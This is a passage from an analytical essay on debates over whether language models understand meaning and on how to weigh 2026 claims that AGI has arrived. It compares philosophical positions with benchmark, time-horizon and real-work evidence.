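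A natural objection is that relations between words can't connect those words to anything outside language. Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from an all-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown characters.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, and they think it matters more for some words than others. Before chemistry, people couldn't have identified water by its composition, but they still knew a good deal about what "water" meant. They accept that the octopus's idea of a coconut is incomplete in the same way.

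Both sides therefore agree that the octopus can't pick out a coconut and that it knows a lot about how people use the word. Bender and Koller call this knowledge a reflection of meaning, while Piantadosi and Hill call it part of meaning. Much of the disagreement is about how to use the word "meaning". The two sides also disagree about how much a system can do with such knowledge, which is an empirical question, and later models have done far better than the story of the bear suggests.

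Under conceptual role theory, too, a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of understanding. Piantadosi and Hill say that only the relations between a model's internal states can show what meanings it has. They cite success on language tasks as encouraging evidence of such relations, but a model can also succeed through shortcuts.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes another reply, from Mandelkern and Linzen, which accepts that meaning involves reference but doesn't require each speaker to have had contact with what they refer to. People can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community with a history of using his name. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in the same way. But a real parrot that picked up the word "Peano" from a mathematician presumably wouldn't be referring to Peano. If the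 model differs from the parrot, the difference must lie in how it uses the name or what it intends by it, which returns the dispute to the questions above.

### Different kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that asking whether machines understand may be too simple. They first warn that test scores can mislead. One benchmark item presents the argument that felons should be allowed to vote and that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The test-taker must choose which statement fits the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people on such items. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer, and when they removed these cues, BERT did no better than guessing.

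Mitchell and Krakauer say human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as compact mental models of cause and effect. Such models let people predict what will happen in new situations from little data. Newton's account of the planets, for example, replaced a complicated system of circles with a single force. Mitchell and Krakauer thought the language models of 2022 showed only limited signs of this ability.

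But they also ask whether "shortcut" is still the right word if statistical patterns on a vast scale produce the same abilities as human understanding. They propose that there may be several modes of understanding, suited to different problems as species are adapted to different environments. Large statistical models would do best on problems that require a huge store of knowledge, and people would do best on problems where little is known but the causes are clear.

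*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer don't define understanding, which makes their proposal hard to test. Their view that people are better suited than models to problems with little information and clear causes also looks weaker now. The ARC-AGI-3 games fit that description, yet GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter mostly needed fewer moves than people.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take understanding to be a grasp of connections, an idea they find in Wittgenstein and many later philosophers. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal mechanism.

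| Level | What the model connects | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | different descriptions of the same thing | a feature that responds to all of them |
| State of the world | facts about things, including changes | links between features, such as Michael Jordan and basketball player |
| Principled | many facts that follow from one rule | a compact circuit that works out the facts instead of storing them |

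Their main example of the conceptual level is a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when a text referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and even without naming it, and when the model received a picture of the bridge. Its strongest activations were only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

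A skeptic can say that any system that predicts text well will have internal values that correlate with the subject, and that this doesn't make such a value a concept. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the feature also affects what the model writes. But forcing the feature so far beyond its normal range is a crude test, and shows only that it steers the model toward the subject. The Dallas experiment, in which swapping the state changed the capital, is better evidence that a model uses a concept to work something out.

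Some researchers cite grokking as evidence of principled understanding. In grokking, a network seems for a long time only to memorize its training examples, then abruptly becomes good at new ones. The network usually becomes simpler internally at the same time, as one would expect if a general method had replaced the memorized cases. Such a change is hard to explain if networks only count which words follow which.

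According to Beckmann and Queloz, memorized text and crude rules of thumb continue to operate in models alongside better mechanisms, so a model doesn't always work at the highest level. It may understand one task and complete another without understanding it. This account fits what researchers have found inside models better than a single verdict on whether models understand. It won't persuade Searle, who would call all of these mechanisms symbol manipulation. Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion depends on accepting their premise that understanding is a grasp of connections.

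### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask when a few right answers are enough to show that someone understands a concept. For people, a few are often enough, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways and exam questions can be chosen to reveal those misunderstandings. For example, someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a well-chosen question exposes it.

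To state the idea exactly, let f(x) be 1 if someone accepts x as a correct use or definition of the concept and 0 if they reject it, and let f* be the correct version of f. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S that no person can get entirely right while misunderstanding the concept. Potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages that were supposedly built to impress visitors, occurs when a model has

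f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

A model might correctly answer every question that would be enough to show that a person understands a concept, yet misapply the concept elsewhere. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, an exam designed for people is not a valid test of a model's understanding.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it recognized that they didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give this combination of answers.

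A correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a term, because people who don't understand a term seldom define it correctly. A model has read many definitions and might be just as likely to give a correct one whether or not it can use the term. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so a correct definition would be no evidence that the model understands the term.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to decide whether something was an example of the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

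In a separate test, nine models wrote examples and non-examples of a concept and later judged whether their own text fitted it. The paper doubles the error rate on yes-or-no tasks so that guessing scores 1. The table shows the rounded share of wrong answers, without the doubling. Its last column instead shows the share of answers that contradicted the model's earlier answer.

| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Judging its own examples |
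|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 2% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

These averages hide large differences between subjects. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of the psychological ones. Economics students wrote the true and false examples for game theory, while the psychological examples were Reddit posts. Three experts judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority opinion counted as correct, so some of the models' answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements. In the writing task, Gemini 2.0 failed on every game theory concept, but those prompts could also require particular payoffs or forbid repeated numbers, so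 a failure doesn't necessarily show that the model misunderstood the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues consider the objection that one correct definition is not enough to show understanding, since a student who can recite the quadratic formula may not be able to use it. They therefore also required several correct classifications before counting a concept as understood, but the models did only modestly better on further examples.

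They also consider whether people would fail the same tasks. They give selected examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't test people on the full set of tasks. This is the study's main weakness, because its argument depends on a claim about people. Plenty of people could define a Shakespearean sonnet and still fail to write one in correct meter. Without a human baseline, the study shows that models often can't use concepts they can define, but not how much they differ from people.

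The last column of the table is relevant to a different explanation, that models sometimes fail to apply what they know. A model that can reject its own bad rhyme had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it while writing, which looks more like a failure of performance than of competence. The two reasoning models in the table, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, almost never contradicted themselves like this. Despite this consistency, R1 did no better than DeepSeek-V3 at writing examples and did worse at editing them.

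Reasoning models looked worse on a further test. Each model answered a question from MMLU correctly, wrote five related questions, and produced both a right answer and a subtly wrong one to each. It then graded those answers without being told which was which. Overall, the grades conflicted with what the model had been asked to produce about 31% of the time, and for o3-mini the figure was 33%. In one case, Claude correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but did not agree with this answer when grading it.

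The paper calls this rate a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also approve its own mistakes. The bound holds only if every conflict comes from a misunderstanding. Some conflicts could instead come from a careless slip or from strict grading, since the grader was instructed to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct.

The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones. But Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a similar inconsistency in the strongest models they tested, which could recognize the faulty steps in their own proofs. Whatever this inconsistency is called, it is a reason to test whether a system can use a concept instead of asking it for an explanation.

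### What would change each side's mind

Most of these authors don't name a result that would change their minds, but their arguments imply one. Searle comes closest to naming one. He grants that a machine could understand if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and says it is an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry, such as a Martian, could have them. "No" in the last column marks positions that no benchmark result could overturn.

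| Position | What would change its holder's mind | Could a benchmark result do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle: running a program is never enough | For a particular machine, evidence that its physical workings have the brain's power to produce understanding | No |
| Systems reply: the whole may understand when the person inside doesn't | An argument that a whole can't understand unless one of its parts does | No |
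| Robot reply: words need causal links to things | For a particular machine, evidence that its words have the right links | No |
| Bender and Koller: form alone can't teach meaning | A system that trained only on form and reliably matches words to things, such as descriptions to photographs | Possibly, if testers know everything it trained on |
| Stochastic parrots: models intend nothing by their words | Evidence that a model has something to communicate and chooses its words to do so | No |
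| Piantadosi and Hill: meaning lies largely in relations between concepts | Evidence that a model's internal states aren't related as people's concepts are | No, although scores are indirect evidence |
| Mandelkern and Linzen: models may inherit reference | An argument that referring requires something models lack | No |
| Mitchell and Krakauer: there may be several modes of understanding | Evidence that one account of understanding fits both people and machines | Not an existing test for people, but perhaps a new kind of test combined with a look inside the model |
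| Beckmann and Queloz: understanding has levels | Evidence that the features and circuits don't produce the behavior credited to them | No |
| Mancoridis and colleagues: models pass tests without the understanding those tests show in people | Models that apply the concepts they can define as reliably as people do | Yes |

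## Comparing announcements of AGI with the evidence

A company can announce AGI without taking a side in any of these disputes about understanding. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought AGI had arrived. Reports differ on how certain he sounded. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there", but adds that he left readers to decide for themselves. In Fried's report, he said of AGI's arrival that "it might be about this model". *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

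Brockman was therefore giving a hedged personal opinion. In these reports, he does not define AGI or name a score that would count as reaching it. Constantin cites a definition from OpenAI, systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is vaguer than the one in the company's Charter.

He did point to two strengths, Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and its ability to operate a computer, often faster than a person. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. That is a useful improvement, but these figures compare Astra with an older model, not with people.

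Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was less cautious and wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the chips that AI companies need, so his endorsement isn't independent evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and "very poorly defined". If AGI is as poorly defined as Altman says, nobody could show that Brockman's claim is false, which makes the claim much less informative.

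Astra was also not far ahead of its rivals. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164. If Astra is AGI and Fable 5.1 is not, the threshold for AGI must fall in the two-point gap between them on this index, or depend on an ability the index hardly measures, such as learning unfamiliar games.

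### Replies to the announcement

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, but one such task would show only that Astra hasn't matched all human abilities, and many definitions of AGI require just most of them. His stronger objection is that ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system reasons and adapts on the spot, which is only part of intelligence.

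Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because there is no definition or measurement stable enough to judge it by. The same reasoning that justifies rejecting the announcement also justifies not declaring that Astra falls short. She also says a high score can't by itself show that a system has entered a "fundamentally different category of intelligence". That limitation applies to any single benchmark, however well designed.

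Although Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition with 32 others, is a well-known critic, he calls the model pretty impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He finds its notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games "extraordinarily vindicating" because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. But he says nobody knows how robust this ability is, which he calls the key question. He also complains that enthusiasts got early access to the model and skeptics did not.

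Marcus expected Astra to do best on tasks where a program can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Several groups published evidence on that prediction within three months.

### The argument that human-level AI is already here

The most carefully argued case that AGI already exists appeared in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra, so it doesn't depend on anything that model can do. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) is a commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. It concludes that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

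They start from the assumption that humans have general intelligence. They then argue that a machine doesn't need everything people have, since many features of human thought are inessential to intelligence. It also doesn't need to surpass people, which would be superintelligence. That leaves the question of what evidence is enough. People judge each other's intelligence without a single decisive test, so Chen and colleagues propose three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarizes them:

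- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make.

Chen and colleagues judge that leading language models already meet the first two tiers. For the first tier, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites a Turing test from March 2025 in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. Turing's prediction for 2000 amounted to about 30%. Chen and colleagues also criticize skeptics who respond to every success by revising their hypotheses to predict failure just beyond what machines can do now.

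That last complaint is fair when aimed at people who keep adding requirements, but less so for those who stated them in advance, such as Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 only 57% a few months earlier. The Nature article itself mentions a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. But the survey question was about the future of one method, so the result doesn't show that the researchers would reject the three tiers.

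The weakest step in the argument is the comparison with how people judge each other. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a person's wider abilities, but abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Chen and colleagues could answer that someone with severe amnesia is still generally intelligent, so lacking one ability doesn't rule out general intelligence. That seems right about the word "intelligent", but it doesn't help an employer who needs work that requires the missing ability.

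A later, more modest claim shows how much the definition matters. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with people and, as he points out, most actual jobs. By that standard he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Because he defines the term, readers know what he is claiming even if they disagree with the definition or the verdict.

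### Humanity's Last Exam

The expert tier relies on hard academic questions, and models have improved on those very quickly. When models passed 90% on MMLU and similar tests, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors wrote a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes it as a test at the frontier of human knowledge, with images as well as text.

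*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reports a best score of 8% on the full set in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The benchmark's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in independent testing by Artificial Analysis. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so luck explains very little of either result.

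The size of the rise is harder to interpret because the makers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. Tools such as web search also help with questions of this kind, and each question has a fixed answer that a grader can check. The result shows that models can now answer most questions that few people outside a specialty could answer, which they couldn't do two years earlier. It doesn't show whether they could choose a worthwhile question to work on or carry out a project that takes weeks.

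### METR's time horizon

METR, the group that tested models with complicated hints, measures how long a project a model can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. One can write it as

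chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half. METR fits h and b to the model's successes and failures.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Suppose for illustration that b is 1, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The curve then gives these predictions:

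| Time a human expert needs | Predicted chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 34 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 33% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 20% |

Under this assumption, someone who needs 80% reliability can trust the model only with tasks up to a quarter as long as the headline figure. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

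The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people. The people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who knows the code might do a "two-hour" task in much less time. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when graders judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

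### Why longer tasks are harder to measure

The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and its growth has since sped up. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

Estimates of time horizons become less certain as the horizons get longer. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) had by then timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

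The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

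Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

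Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Long tasks are one reason, since paying many experts to spend weeks on each would be slow and expensive. The new set includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also includes more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Open-ended work is hard to measure because people have to judge it, and they may disagree about whether a research plan is good, whereas a program can check whether code runs.

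### Results from real work

Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

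Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements can still save time, but someone has to find and fix the remaining third. Epoch is one small research organization, and its staff were grading AI systems that might replace them, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The contrast with benchmark scores is still informative, and Hong and colleagues give three reasons for it. Test makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the test.

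*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated METR horizon is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on Epoch's index into METR horizons, and part from differences in how each company measured its tasks. These problems make the exact ratio doubtful, but they could hardly account for a factor of 33 by themselves.

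Economists have found a similar gap between the work people do with AI and what reaches customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

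This is weak evidence about what the models can do on their own. The extra code might be poor, but people might also not have reviewed it yet, or companies might not have enough worthwhile products to build. It is better evidence that coding activity can rise without an equal rise in economic value. Anyone applying the Charter's definition would need to measure economic value.

### Tasks that need judgment

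In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that OpenAI's own data showed a similar weakness on work that relies heavily on judgment.

*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests models' judgment in AI safety research by asking them which of two research proposals is better, across 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a person. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

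With only 92 pairs, the standard error for someone who guesses is about 5.2 points, so guessing would usually give between 40% and 60%. The best model's result is at the edge of that range. A score slightly below 50% likewise wouldn't show that a model judges worse than chance. The gap between 60% and 77% is over three times the standard error and much harder to attribute to chance. Experts' disagreement about which proposals are good also limits how well any system could do.

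These results don't show that newer models are worse in general. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wanted. This description is based on a collection of users' opinions, not a controlled test, but it fits the other results.

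Judgment tasks have their own problems of construct validity. If a model's assessment of what makes a good evaluation differs from that of METR's staff, the cause may be poor judgment or a lack of information about what METR already has and needs. Giving the models more background would help separate these explanations.

### Two readings of the same gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' failures, but said much more work is needed.

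A plausible cause of such a gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly tell whether a new research direction was a good choice. If this is the cause, models will keep doing better on checkable tasks than on tasks that require judgment until developers find another way to train judgment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reads the evidence very differently. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's authors all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. On this view, a weakness in judgment will not last long, because AI will help build its own successors.

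Their main evidence is an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one company, Anthropic, which METR investigated with access to internal information. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

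Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

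Both readings are consistent with the same measurements, since AI can double the speed of research while people still choose the directions. They differ on whether people will remain necessary for that. If models keep failing at judgment, the people who supply it will become the bottleneck and the acceleration should level off, but it could continue if faster research produces models with better judgment. Repeated tests of open-ended work would help to decide between the two readings, but one rerun of TASTE is too little to show a trend.

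Neither reading supports the claim that in September 2026 AI could already replace people at almost everything. A forecast that AI will probably match the best AI researchers in 2027 implies that AI does not match them yet.

### The bet on ten tasks

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had worked at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

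On the day Astra came out, Marcus, one of the bettors, wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This was his opinion, not a ruling by the judges. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that AI may be close to succeeding at the video game task, but the benchmark uses only simple grid games, while the task covers almost any new video game. The bet has over a year left.

It is useful mainly because both sides wrote down what would count before they knew the results. The tasks also show how much two definitions of progress can differ, since a model could fail all ten and still be very useful. A model that passed the proof task might also be no help with a screenplay.

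### Mistakes in both directions

People have often been more excited about a new model than the evidence justified. Marcus recalls in *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that many people sincerely expected GPT-5 to be AGI. When it came out in August 2025, users complained that it still failed simple problems.

Skeptics have made the opposite mistake. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Marcus's published lists of things GPT models got wrong, and reported in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* that later versions fixed most of them. Marcus replied that better answers to particular questions didn't fix the underlying problem, which was that the systems had no real model of the world. The distinction was reasonable, because a developer can correct an error without fixing its cause. But four years later Marcus praised Astra for building world models, at least in some of its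 work.

Some reversals took only months. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026, and Astra matched the human baseline that September. The spring scores had made it easy to conclude that language models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game. Chollet had expected the benchmark to last about a year.

Forecasters who follow the field closely also get this wrong. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance to anything over about 40 hours. Weeks later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she raised her guess to over 100 hours. If the estimate of about a work week for Astra is right, her first guess was too low and her second may be too high.

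A failure is most likely to last when someone can explain why it happens and newer models still show it. Poor judgment on open-ended work currently meets both conditions. But the explanation depends on how developers train models today, so it isn't a reason to think the weakness is permanent.

### Questions for the next announcement

1. Which definition of AGI is the speaker using, and did they choose it before they saw the results?
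2. Is this the company's official claim or one person's opinion, and what does the speaker stand to gain?
3. Did the model have tools, memory or time that the people and older models in the comparison did not?
4. How far ahead is it of the best rival model, and is the difference larger than chance would explain?
5. How does it do on work that no program can grade, and who graded that work?
6. Which tasks does it still fail that most people can do?
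7. Could independent testers, including skeptics, examine the model and publish everything they found?
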